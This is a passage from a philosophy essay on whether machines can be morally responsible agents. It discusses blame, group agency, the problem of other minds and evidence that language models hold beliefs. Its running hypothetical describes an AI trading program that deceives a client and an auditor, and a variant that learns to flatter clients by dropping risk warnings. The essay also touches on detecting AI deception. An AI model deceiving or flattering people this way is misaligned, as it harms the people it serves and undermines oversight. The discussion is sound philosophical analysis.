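Gogoshin also points out that people rarely ask why someone did the right thing. Someone who helps a stranger only to impress onlookers gets the same approval as someone who cares about the stranger. We cannot observe motives directly, and people often make up reasons for their actions afterwards. Our practices therefore mostly reward and produce good behaviour, whatever the reasons behind it. Gogoshin concludes that being a responsible agent requires only the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms demand. A robot with this capacity would be responsible and belong to the moral community. It would lack what Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, acting on moral reasons for their own sake, but Gogoshin suspects that many humans lack it too. Gogoshin leaves to others the question of whether engineers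 can build such a robot.

Blame can make people more responsive to moral reasons they already had, as McGeer describes, and this effect is missing from the example of the broken promise. The man knew he had promised, but he may have thought it didn't matter much. If he learns from being blamed that his friend carried a wardrobe down four flights of stairs alone, he may give promises more weight in future.

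Gogoshin's standard also has an odd result. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them reliably, even though other people treat them as responsible. A broker who had cheated every client for twenty years would then not be a responsible agent, while a robot that had never broken a moral norm would be. In practice, people see the habitual cheat as a clear target for blame, which is awkward for Gogoshin's account because Gogoshin claims to take the standard from such practices.

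Another difficulty is that the robot may not need anyone to hold it responsible. Gogoshin says that humans must be sensitive to approval and disapproval to learn to follow moral norms, but that machines need not be. A robot that behaved perfectly when it left the factory would therefore count as responsible, even if nobody ever praised or blamed it and it would not notice if they did. Yet that robot would not be taking part in the practice of holding responsible.

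Gogoshin accepts that robots could not feel the sting of blame or feel guilty, and that blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum". One reply is that someone can be responsible for a wrong even if it would never be appropriate to blame them. Another is that victims of human offenders often get no satisfaction either, for example when addiction has wrecked the offender's life. Gogoshin suggests that institutions could compensate the victims in such cases and help offenders make amends, and that similar institutions could deal with harm by robots. Compensation would help the trading program's client, but it would not show that the program was responsible, since governments also compensate people for floods.

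### Different kinds of responsibility

People do blame machines, at least in experiments. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group agent and a robot run by AI. Studies of automated cars conflict. One found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, while another found that people blamed automated drivers more. So existing practice doesn't clearly show how people treat machines, let alone how they should treat them.

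Holding a robot responsible in real life is also much harder than answering a questionnaire about it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, say that it is hard even to understand what this could mean in practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) suggests that one thing would be missing. People who talk to one another keep a kind of score of what each has claimed or promised and whether they were entitled to. They assess what an AI system produces in the same way, but the system does not assess them in return, as children start to do early. But banks already use software that records who has missed a payment and refuses them credit. Anyone who denies that this software keeps score has to explain why, and the explanation will probably refer to what the software understands.

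In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) argues that a machine might have some kinds of responsibility without others. As Gogoshin explains, he adapts a theory by David Shoemaker, on which three kinds of responsibility depend on different features of an agent. An act is attributable to an agent when it reflects the agent's character. An agent is answerable for an act when the act reflects its judgments about what was worth doing, so that others can ask it for its reasons. It is accountable for an act when the act shows how much regard it has for other people. Suppose the trading program could explain why it had ranked the worthless fund above the others, but gave no weight to its clients' interests. It might then be answerable for the sale without being accountable for it.

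In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a short companion article replying to a critic, Tigard denies that AI systems are similar enough to us to have the same sorts of responsibility as other humans. He thinks that our attitudes and practices come before facts about who is responsible, and that we can adapt them to new kinds of agent. Dividing responsibility into kinds helps because the client can then demand an explanation from the program without having to decide whether to resent it. But each kind still depends on a feature of the agent. To tell whether the program is answerable, we have to know whether its explanation reports the judgments that led to the sale or is a plausible story composed afterwards.

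Stahl separates responsibility from the agent's features more completely. In *Responsible Computers?* (2006), he argues that people ascribe responsibility to achieve social goals, and that they could do this with computers whether or not computers are agents or persons. He calls the result quasi-responsibility. For example, a stock exchange might suspend a program after three suspicious trades, publish its record and require it to pass a test before trading again. These measures could protect investors even if the program understood none of them. Inspectors similarly take unsafe cars off the road, though nobody calls the cars responsible. The prefix "quasi" matters because, without it, people might start to think that the exchange had dealt with the culprit.

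### Blaming a system that engineers can retrain

If clients could send complaints straight to the trading program, the complaints could change it in several ways. In one version, they persuade an engineer to repair the program by reducing the value it places on commissions. In another, the program treats every angry message as a penalty and becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did just before. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which Gogoshin suggests as a way for people to reform robots by reacting to them. In a third version, the program reads a client's message, works out that he did not know what the fund was worth, and from then on tells clients about the risks of any fund it recommends.

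Only the third version responds to what the client says. The second would learn just as much from an unjustified complaint as from a justified one. If clients got angry whenever it warned them that their favourite shares were risky, it would learn to stop warning them. Human brokers also learn to flatter their clients, but a good broker can see that a complaint is unfair and keep giving the warning. Being open to blame in the way that matters for moral agency therefore includes being able to reject blame that is unfair.

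People often blame one another unjustly. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites the philosopher Kate Manne, who argues that reactive attitudes often reflect differences in power and pressure vulnerable groups into behaving as others expect. People may resent a woman for turning down work that nobody would have asked a man to do. A machine that learned from disapproval, whether or not it was justified, would pick up these prejudices along with any moral norms. Gogoshin sees a similar danger for humans, because blame can distract them from moral reasons by making them worry about embarrassment.

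Even the third version of the program differs from a human broker, because its owners can undo what it has learned. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, base an argument against machine agency on this difference. They argue that a moral agent in a government department, where rewards and penalties keep officials in line, must be open to dissuasion and able to understand and negotiate responsibilities. Humans have lasting aversions to losing their liberty, status or physical safety, and cannot simply switch these off. Many social animals have lasting aversions too, and some AI systems can arguably understand a text, but Schmitz and Bryson say that only adult humans meet both requirements.

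Engineers can easily make an AI system respond to penalties, but they can just as easily make it stop. They can also delete its memory of a penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore deny that deleting or disconnecting a harmful program, as Floridi and Sanders propose, is a punishment. They compare it to swatting a fly. Their argument depends only on whether a penalty can reliably influence the system, not on whether machines are conscious, which they think philosophers have discussed too much.

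The argument is strong in the case of the trading program. The firm profits from the program's sales and controls its settings. If regulators penalised the program for selling worthless funds, the firm could remove the program's aversion to the penalty and keep selling them. The firm might offer to pay a human broker's fines, but it can't remove her aversion to prison. Regulators who want to stop the sales would do better to penalise the firm.

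The argument is weaker as a general account of moral agency. A conscientious broker might keep her promises simply because she made them, even if all penalties disappeared. She would be a moral agent because she responds to moral reasons, whether or not threats could deter her. Schmitz and Bryson can answer that they are describing the agency needed by a bureaucracy, which must work with less conscientious people. Their point about alteration also depends on how people build and control machines. If no single party could change a program's aims or erase what it had learned, its owners would find it much harder to undo the effects of a penalty. Schmitz and Bryson doubt that a government could rely on such a system or would want one, but that is no reason to think it could not be a moral agent.

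### Companies

Critics of Véliz point out that people blame companies, and this practice is another test of whether people could hold machines responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents with judgments and aims of their own. Suppose a firm will withdraw a fund only if the fund is nearly worthless and its clients have been misled, and the firm's three directors vote separately on the two questions.

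| Director | Is the fund nearly worthless? | Did the clients misunderstand it? | Should the firm withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors answer yes to each of the first two questions, so the firm's rule requires it to withdraw the fund, even though most of them think it should not. The firm's decision follows from its procedure and the judgments it has adopted, so we can't find it by asking what most directors want.

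List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List later extended this approach to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to Gogoshin, List suggests that a company can meet the requirement of moral judgment through compliance departments and ethics committees, and that other artificial agents could plausibly meet it too. Philosophers who accept that groups have beliefs and intentions usually identify these with functional states that others can interpret as such. In *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents can have intentional states in the same sense as groups do.

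Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that corporate agents can have the capacities that make guilt important for moral agency, in reply to the objection that a company cannot feel guilty. After a scandal, a company might recognise that it had done wrong, give this weight in its later decisions, apologise, and change its procedures to prevent a repeat. If it did all this because of its own policies and commitments, it would have something that works as guilt does, whether or not it felt anything.

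These arguments support the view that a responsible agent need not be conscious as a whole, but they give less support to blaming a machine with no conscious parts. When clients blame the investment firm, an employee who reads their letters may feel ashamed and press her colleagues to change the policy. The owners also want to avoid losing money to fines. Blame influences companies largely by influencing people, and the trading program contains no people. Björnsson and Hess could say that what matters is whether the firm changes in the right way, and that a program might do the same by other means. But this would be a prediction about programs, which our experience with companies cannot confirm.

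Companies also cause difficulties for Schmitz and Bryson. A company's aversion to penalties is less secure than a person's, because its owners can close it and open another under a new name. Yet Schmitz and Bryson allow that legal entities, as well as individual humans, could be accountable for AI systems. If regulators can make a company answerable by controlling how its owners dissolve or reorganise it, an agent's aversions need not be permanent by nature. It may be enough that other people can prevent the agent from escaping the consequences.

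List and Pettit also defend holding some groups responsible before they are fully fit for it, because this may lead them to set up the procedures they lack. They compare this to the way parents treat their children. Both groups and children can come to judge their own conduct after others have held them responsible. A program whose engineers make every correction never comes to judge its own conduct, however well it behaves.

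### The demarcation problem

Behdadi and Munthe end by raising what they call the demarcation problem for their own approach. A test strict enough to exclude all machines from a practice may also exclude some humans who belong in it, and a test that includes all of those humans may let in some machines that we have no good reason to include.

A woman with an intellectual disability who shares a flat with two friends may fail Schmitz and Bryson's test because she could not negotiate the rules of a government department. But she keeps her promises about the washing-up, apologises when she forgets, and is hurt when her friends break their promises to her. Her friends are right to hold her responsible for her share of the work. If we relax the test to include her, requiring only that someone keep simple agreements and respond to complaints, a scheduling program that keeps appointments, and apologises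 and rearranges them when a user complains, might also pass.

The demarcation problem is less serious than the parity premise would be, because it concerns the humans who are hardest to distinguish from machines by their abilities, rather than every test and humans in general. Most adults would pass almost any test philosophers have suggested, and people could go on blaming brokers whatever they decided about the woman in the flat. Behdadi and Munthe even allow that there might be good moral grounds for excluding some people we now include. But the people at risk of exclusion may find it hard to defend their own place in the practice.

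The practice-first view can reduce the problem because it does not have to base inclusion on abilities alone. If the woman's friends quietly did her chores and never expected anything of her, they would demean her and deny her the chance to become more independent. Expecting nothing of the scheduling program does not demean it. Her friends therefore have reasons to hold her responsible that do not apply to a machine with similar abilities, and they need not rely on the bare fact that she is human. However, these reasons depend on her having feelings and a life that can go well or badly, so facts about minds would still matter, though now because they determine whom exclusion can hurt.

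A practice can also include or exclude the wrong individuals. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, points out that slave societies refused to recognise people as moral agents although those people plainly had the necessary capacities. Users may make the opposite mistake with AI companions and treat them as moral agents even if they lack those capacities. If moral agency consisted only in being included in the practice, slaveholders could not have been mistaken about the agency of the people they enslaved.

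Stenseke himself proposes that capacities and practices construct each other. Evolution and culture gave humans abilities that made moral practices possible, and those practices in turn developed the abilities. The same happens on a smaller scale as a child grows up and in everyday dealings between adults. He thinks our interactions with machines are not yet stable and regular enough to produce shared expectations in this way. He also suggests that relationships with machines need not follow the human model.

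This is a convincing account of how people become moral agents, and it explains why neither capacities nor practices seem sufficient alone. It is less helpful when the two conflict. The slaveholders' practice was well established, and the right response was to change it to fit the capacities of the people it excluded. Anyone who says this is treating some capacities as a reason to include people, whether or not the practice already recognises those capacities. A defender of the practice-first view can accept this, but then has to say which capacities give such a reason.

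### Usefulness and desert

The main objection to justifying blame by its effects is that blame can be useful even when nobody deserves it. Suppose the investment firm's clients are about to panic, and the firm could calm them by publicly blaming a junior broker who has done nothing wrong. This might prevent large losses, but it would be unjust to her. R. Jay Wallace, whom Tigard cites, objects that accounts based on consequences do not fully explain the attitudes involved in blame and may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from other people.

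Vargas can reply by distinguishing what justifies the whole practice from what justifies blame in a particular case. The rules of football exist partly to make good games, but a referee should not award a penalty because the match has become dull. Likewise, a practice of blame may be justified because it makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, while its rules permit blaming only those who did wrong without an excuse. A practice with such rules would probably work better than one that allowed scapegoats, since brokers would have little reason to be honest if honesty did not protect them from blame.

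Critics may still think this is the wrong explanation. The junior broker's complaint is that she did nothing wrong, and it would be just as strong if blaming innocent people made everyone else more honest. Vargas's defenders can reply that her complaint is justified because the rules of the practice are about what people deserve, and that the effects of the practice explain only why it is worth having. This reply is good enough for ordinary cases. But if scapegoating really did improve people, the defenders would have to accept it or admit that fairness matters independently of moral improvement. The second option is more plausible, and it leaves them with a mixed theory.

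Gogoshin would give up the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and keep the forward-looking parts of the practice. But Gogoshin also suggests that resentment may change people's behaviour more effectively when it is sincere, and that sincere resentment may depend on believing that the offender could have done otherwise. If so, the practice might work best among people who believe something Gogoshin thinks is false. A client who blamed the trading program only because he had read that this improved its performance would be giving it feedback without resenting it.

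Separating the practice from particular cases does more to justify blaming humans than to justify blaming machines. The present rules direct blame at those who showed too little regard for others and had no excuse or exemption. If the trading program is not capable of regard, blaming it breaks these rules, however useful the blame might be. People could adopt different rules for machines, but they would have to show that the new practice was worth having on its own merits.

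The worry about injustice is also different for machines. The junior broker suffers when the firm blames her for something she didn't do. If the trading program feels nothing and has no interests, undeserved blame does it no wrong. Blaming the program could instead wrong the client, if he has to accept its apology in place of an answer from the firm. It could also wrong anyone exposed to the same risk because the firm blamed the program and avoided changing its own conduct.

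## Whether the problem of other minds defeats the mental-state view

The broker's client has never observed her thoughts. He infers from what she said, did and stood to gain that she meant to cheat him. Tollon argues that we judge everyone's mind from outward signs like these, and that this defeats Johnson's account of moral agency.

### Tollon's argument

We can set out the argument in six steps.

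1. On Johnson's account, a moral agent must have internal mental states of the right kind.
2. Our only evidence of another being's mental states is its outward behaviour.
3. Outward behaviour cannot prove that these states exist.
4. So nobody can verify that other humans are moral agents on Johnson's account.
5. An acceptable account must preserve the status of humans as moral agents.
6. So Johnson's account is not acceptable.

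In support of steps 2 and 3, Tollon points out that we can't open someone's skull and read her beliefs off her brain. He allows that more precise neuroscience might one day give us some access to mental states, but sees no guarantee of it. He thinks that for now we have to choose between speculating about hidden states and relying on cues anyone can observe, and that the cues are safer.

Tollon does not discard mental states entirely. He concludes that anyone who wants to count humans as moral agents must treat "the presence of apparent internal states of the requisite kind" as a necessary condition. He seems to mean that the appearance is enough by itself, since he goes on to defend an account that does not require the states to exist. If he meant instead that the appearance is evidence of real mental states, the states would still matter, and he would only have described how we detect them.

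Even so, the concession adds a condition that his functional account does not include. The email filter meets his three criteria, but nobody watching it hide a hospital letter would think it appeared to mean harm. If he keeps that condition, he needs a stricter functional account, on which a moral agent must at least behave as though it had reasons.

### Being a moral agent and being able to tell

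Step 4 is about what we can verify, while step 5 is about who is a moral agent. Long before anyone knew about insulin, physicians recognised diabetes partly by the patient's constant thirst. They could not observe what was wrong inside the body, but they would have been wrong to conclude that diabetes was simply thirst, and some equally thirsty patients had another disease. Johnson's condition similarly concerns what makes someone a moral agent, and she can agree with Tollon that we have to rely on behaviour to find out who meets it.

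Tollon could answer that moral agency, unlike diabetes, is part of a public practice, and that people who have to decide whom to blame can't use a condition nobody could ever check. This is a good objection to conditions that have no outward signs, but beliefs and intentions do have them. The broker's emails, her questions about when the bonus would arrive and the version of events she gave her supervisor are signs of what she knew and wanted.

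Step 3 also sets the standard too high. Tollon is right that we cannot prove "with certainty" that other people have mental states, but we can prove little else with certainty. Criminal courts regularly decide whether a defendant intended to kill, and they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty. A demand for certainty would also defeat the functional view. Someone could fake the film of an agent interacting with its surroundings, and observers can only infer from a program's behaviour that it has changed its own rules. Tollon himself says that outward cues support "relatively sound judgements".

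Tollon could drop the demand for certainty and claim instead that behaviour gives us no good reason to believe in other minds. But then the client would have no good reason to think that the broker lied to him rather than made a mistake, and the practice Tollon wants to protect depends on telling lies from mistakes.

A better version of the argument rests only on consistency. If behaviour is good enough evidence that the broker has beliefs, it should also be good enough evidence that a machine behaving the same way has them. This version is much more plausible, but it is no longer an objection to the mental-state view, because the dispute is now only about which beings have mental states, not about whether moral agents need them.

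### Whether the evidence carries over to machines

Philosophers have two standard answers to the problem of other minds. The argument from analogy starts from one's own case. When I burn my hand, I feel pain and snatch it away. Other people have bodies like mine and snatch their hands away too, so they probably feel pain as well. Critics object that this generalises from a single example. The other answer is an inference to the best explanation, which is how detectives and doctors reason. If a broker hides a fund's accounts from her client, tells him the fund is safe and keeps her own money out of it, the hypothesis that she knows the fund is nearly worthless explains all of this far better than any rival.

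The argument from analogy gives little support to the claim that machines have minds, because machines do not have bodies like ours. An inference to the best explanation need not depend on bodily similarity. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, apply it to chatbots built on language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagines a lifelong pen-pal. We would never doubt that the pen-pal had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to start doubting just because the letters turned out to come from a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have less evidence with a chatbot than with a person we meet, but they think we should ascribe a mind to something that seems rational and motivated until we find a reason not to.

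Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, gives an argument very close to the parity premise. Li imagines a machine that nobody could distinguish from a human by observing or interacting with it. Anyone who denied that it was conscious would have to say it lacked something we can't detect by those means, such as inner feeling, the right biological material or the right origin. But we do not check other people for these things before treating them as conscious. Li concludes that we must either ascribe consciousness to the machine, doubt that other people are conscious, or admit that we are inconsistent. This conclusion is about what we are entitled to believe, and Li does not claim that the machine would be conscious.

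Li treats origin and material as though they were as hidden as feelings, but we can find out that a machine came from a factory. Li replies that we don't inspect people's insides before deciding that they have minds. We don't need to, because we already know how people come into the world.

What we know about the source of a behaviour can change what it is evidence for. When an actress weeps on stage, the audience doesn't conclude that she is unhappy, because it knows she is following a script. But nobody who learns about scripts starts to doubt the grief of mourners at a funeral. Similarly, we could have a reason to doubt that a machine has mental states without having any reason to doubt that other people do.

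Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, offer such a reason. They think we should assume by default that aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways would be conscious. Otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious while equally sophisticated creatures elsewhere were not. This default no longer holds when designers have built something to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. Slides for a workshop talk by Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add that the mimicry argument does not apply to AI that works on other principles, so their distinction is not between living things and machines. A robot that began to describe an inner life without having learned from human descriptions would have a much better claim to consciousness than a chatbot trained on millions of them.

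The lack of a shared biology is a separate reason for doubt. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* uses the same Copernican reasoning to argue that consciousness does not need our kind of body. It argues that the universe contains at least a thousand species with sophisticated behaviour, that they are made of substantially different materials, and that some of those made of different materials are conscious. If so, consciousness is possible in more than one material, but this does not show that silicon is one of them.

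*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that we can't yet justify a verdict on whether an advanced AI system is conscious, because nobody has a deep explanation of why any physical process is conscious. What we know from ordinary human cases can guide our judgments about patients in a vegetative state, and even about animals whose brains share information in a similar way to ours. But a computer is so unlike these humans and animals that the same evidence doesn't support a conclusion either way.

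These doubts about consciousness do much less to weaken the evidence for beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a fact about a model's training can undermine a mental explanation of its behaviour only if the two explanations compete. To continue the text "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small problem in logic, so it may have learned to reason as a way of predicting the next word. Both "it only predicts words" and "it reasons" would then be true, just as facts about the broker's neurons do not rule out that she had a motive. Reports of feelings are different because a model trained on countless human descriptions of pain would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt any, so its training fully explains them.

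Suppose the firm rebuilds its trading program around a language model. After the client loses his savings, the program writes that it feels terrible about what happened. It also tells an auditor that the fund holds no assets, and it moves the firm's own money out of the fund. The apology is weak evidence of remorse, since the program learned from human writing, where such apologies are common. The statement to the auditor and the transfer are better evidence that the program had the information that the fund was worthless, because that would explain both.

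The parity premise therefore looks wrong about consciousness, at least for machines that learn from human descriptions of experience. We have good evidence that brokers feel things and a specific reason to distrust similar evidence from the program. Humans and machines are closer to parity on beliefs, but this does not help the argument against the mental-state view, because we can show well enough that humans have beliefs and might one day show that a machine does.

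### Treating a machine as if it had a mind

Some philosophers think we can decide how to treat machines without settling whether they have mental states. According to Behdadi and Munthe, Johansson proposed in 2010 that moral agents need beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but that we should treat something as if it had these states when it shows the outward features we usually take as signs of them. In practice, a machine that behaved like a moral agent would count as one.

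Behdadi and Munthe see three ways to understand Johansson's view. Johansson might mean that consciousness is distinct from its outward signs but only the signs matter in practice, or that consciousness is nothing more than those signs. Johansson might also be leaving the nature of consciousness open and making only a recommendation about practice. Behdadi and Munthe prefer this last reading because it involves the least controversial claims.

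Johansson's approach lets us keep a real mental-state requirement and still treat some machines as moral agents, unless we read it as identifying consciousness with its signs. We rely on observable features to judge whether something is a moral agent, but Johansson, unlike Floridi and Sanders, does not conclude that the concept should be defined only by those features. Similarly, a coastguard crew that doesn't know whether a missing sailor is alive can sensibly search as if he were, without redefining "alive" as "not yet found dead".

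The requirement also determines when to stop acting as if something were true. If the crew find the sailor's body, they call off the search. Similarly, the firm might have fitted its program with a recorded apology that plays after every large loss. A client who doesn't know this might reasonably treat the program as if it were sorry, but the engineer who installed the recording could not. The as-if approach works only while the signs are good evidence, so it does not avoid the doubts about mimicry.

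Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, goes further and proposes that we stop asking what machines really are. He thinks we already treat one another according to appearances. We complain to a colleague without first checking whether he has free will, and we treat dogs as if they had thoughts without checking that either. He concludes that if a robot appeared to us as a moral agent, we would be justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it.

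To pass this demanding test, a robot would have to seem free, rational, self-conscious, morally sensitive and able to imagine how others are affected. Coeckelbergh thought that no existing robot passed, and that until one did, people should blame robots' designers and users for the harm robots caused. He criticises Floridi and Sanders for assuming, as their opponents do, that philosophers can find out what lies behind appearances.

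Coeckelbergh says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, even though a court can reach only appearances. But it is hard to explain why without mentioning what really happened. Suppose the broker weeps in court and seems bewildered by the loss, and then the prosecutor produces an email in which she joked about the worthless fund. Coeckelbergh can call the email another appearance, but the judges will trust it more than the tears because they think it is a better guide to what she knew.

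Coeckelbergh's account also has a consequence that most people would find hard to accept. He says virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and punishment, such as making a robot look unhappy, and that this holds whether we ascribe the responsibility to "a human, a dog or a robot". If all our judgments of responsibility rest on appearances, it seems nobody should really blame the broker. Coeckelbergh partly welcomes this, since he thinks we should be more cautious about punishing people. But he started from appearances because he thought our practices were mostly in order, and this consequence conflicts with that idea.

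John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, which Li summarises, holds that if a robot performs in the same way as a being that has moral status, consistency requires us to give the robot a similar status. Danaher bases this on the limits of what we can know about anyone's inner life. His thesis is about how we should treat robots, so it primarily concerns moral patients. Someone could extend it to moral agents by saying that a machine that performs like a responsible adult should count as responsible.

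The example of the weeping actress counts against both versions. Consistency requires treating equal evidence equally, but the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. A defender of ethical behaviourism might ask what we would do if we discovered that an old friend had come from a laboratory. Few of us would decide that she had never been able to wrong us or forgive us. This strong reply shows that a long history with someone can outweigh a surprising fact about her origin. We would probably conclude that the laboratory had somehow made a person, but we would be much less sure of that if we then learned that its engineers had built her to imitate a friend and keep us spending money.

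### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

The answer depends partly on what beliefs and desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's starting description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and changed its plans to suit their answers. The table shows what the main theories imply about such an agent.

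| Theory | What it takes to believe or want something | Does the Smallville agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and think in certain ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as the rational result of those beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Representationalism | An inner representation with that content, which helps to cause behaviour | Yes, because sentences in its memory guide what it does |
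| Wide dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, think and also feel in certain ways | Only as a borderline case, if it feels nothing |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that work as beliefs and desires do in the scientific theory of human psychology | Perhaps not, since its workings differ so much from ours |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on most theories, such agents have beliefs and desires. The table also shows why two people could agree about everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it wanted a party.

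Sceptics often point to mistakes that they think no one with real understanding would make. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon treating his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. But people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. A single failure may show only that something interfered with an ability. A clearer test would be whether a model's answers and choices are consistent with one another across many cases.

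Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test. They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each kind, they took 500 cases and asked a model 16 questions about each. Some questions asked how likely something was, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

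They then supposed that behind all 16 answers there was a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model takes the action, and the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* separately for each question. If *β* is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, and the model tends to act once *z* passes a threshold. They kept the formula simple because a flexible enough one could reproduce any behaviour from a single number, and successful predictions would then be no evidence about belief.

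Finally, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The strongest models also remained predictable when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the problem areas and tested it on the third.

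This is good evidence that a capable model's answers do not simply depend on the wording of each question. It is less clear whether it is evidence of belief, and Smolin and Wilder leave open what belief ultimately is. A weather service that calculated a 70 per cent chance of rain and used the figure to advise farmers, cyclists and wedding planners would show the same kind of consistency. An interpretationist can reply that we understand the weather service without ascribing beliefs to it, but that ascribing beliefs to a language model is the most useful way we have to predict what it will say about kidneys, werewolves and experiments.

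The experiment shows much less about desires and intentions. In many of the questions, Smolin and Wilder gave the model its goal, such as by stating how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to test a healthy one. A model can follow such instructions without wanting anything of its own. This matters for moral agency because Johnson requires an intention as well as a belief. For example, a broker who knows that a fund is worthless has done nothing wrong until she decides to sell it.

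### Reasons for doubt

Two other works are more sceptical about beliefs in language models. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers whether degrees of belief are the best explanation of abilities such as spatial reasoning. It finds that they are a possible explanation but that calling them the best one would be a stretch. Smolin and Wilder later strengthened the case for this explanation by testing degrees of belief directly against a wide range of choices, but they did not compare it with every rival.

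*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things in the world. It replies that even if he is right, the model need not mean anything by them. A road sign that reads "Oxford 12" is about Oxford, but the sign has no thoughts about the city. The reply is sound, and it shows that we can't infer beliefs from meaningful text alone. It has less force against evidence from a model's decisions, because a road sign doesn't make decisions.

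The beliefs of language models may also be too unstable to support responsibility. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that these beliefs depend much more on context than those of humans or animals. A change in the surrounding text can easily alter them, and models often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model is told that it is a dishonest salesman and then praises a worthless fund, it is hard to tell whether the model is lying, acting or mistaken.

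This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's findings. A model's answers may fit together well within one context and change in another, and Smolin and Wilder report that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons through a problem. They therefore ask whether the beliefs belong to the underlying model, one running copy of it, or a character that the copy is playing. The client faces the same difficulty if he wants to complain, because the copy that sold him the fund may have stopped running a few minutes later. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a copy that lasted only a few minutes could conceivably have feelings, but they doubt that it could be a person, because persons exercise their moral capacities over a whole life.

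### Looking inside a model

We can get evidence about a machine from its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a neural network. For example, they may look for a pattern of activity that appears when the network processes true statements but not false ones, then alter the pattern and see whether the network's answers change. Tollon argued that we can't look into one another's skulls to find beliefs. But researchers can record every internal step of a language model, change one and run the same conversation again, which no neurologist could do with the broker.

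We could learn a good deal about the rebuilt trading program from such research. Suppose researchers found a pattern that was active when the program dealt with worthless funds, including the one it sold to the client. If removing the pattern made the program stop moving the firm's own money out of those funds, that would be strong evidence that it had used the information that they were worthless. If the researchers also found that it had worked out in advance which wording would keep the client from asking questions, they would have some evidence that it intended to deceive him.

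Looking inside a network provides valuable evidence about what a model believes, but researchers still have to interpret the patterns they find. A pattern that occurred alongside true statements without affecting anything the model did would not be a belief on any of the theories in the table that explain belief by its effects. Researchers therefore need a theory of belief, and they need to test their interpretations against behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes how this affects attempts to detect lying. To test a detector, researchers need clear examples of a model deceiving someone, but whether an answer is deliberate deception depends on what the model believed.

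Evidence of this kind can support claims about intentional states because most theories define those states at least partly by what they do. It provides much less support for claims about consciousness. If researchers traced the program's apology to an internal state that also made it more careful with later clients, they would have shown that the apology was more than a stock phrase, but not that being in that state felt like anything. A philosopher who thinks that moral agents must be able to feel, as Himma and Véliz do, could accept these findings and still not know whether the program was capable of wronging its client.

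## What blame and excuses depend on

A camera above a hospital bed records a nurse as she picks up a syringe, connects it to a patient's drip and presses the plunger. The syringe contains ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, and the patient dies. Any of these stories would fit the film:

- The nurse had two syringes on her tray and picked up the wrong one.
- A pharmacist had put the wrong label on the syringe. The nurse checked the label carefully and had no reason to doubt it.
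- A man had told the nurse that he would kill her daughter unless she gave this injection.
- The patient had left the nurse his house in his will, and she did not want to wait for it.

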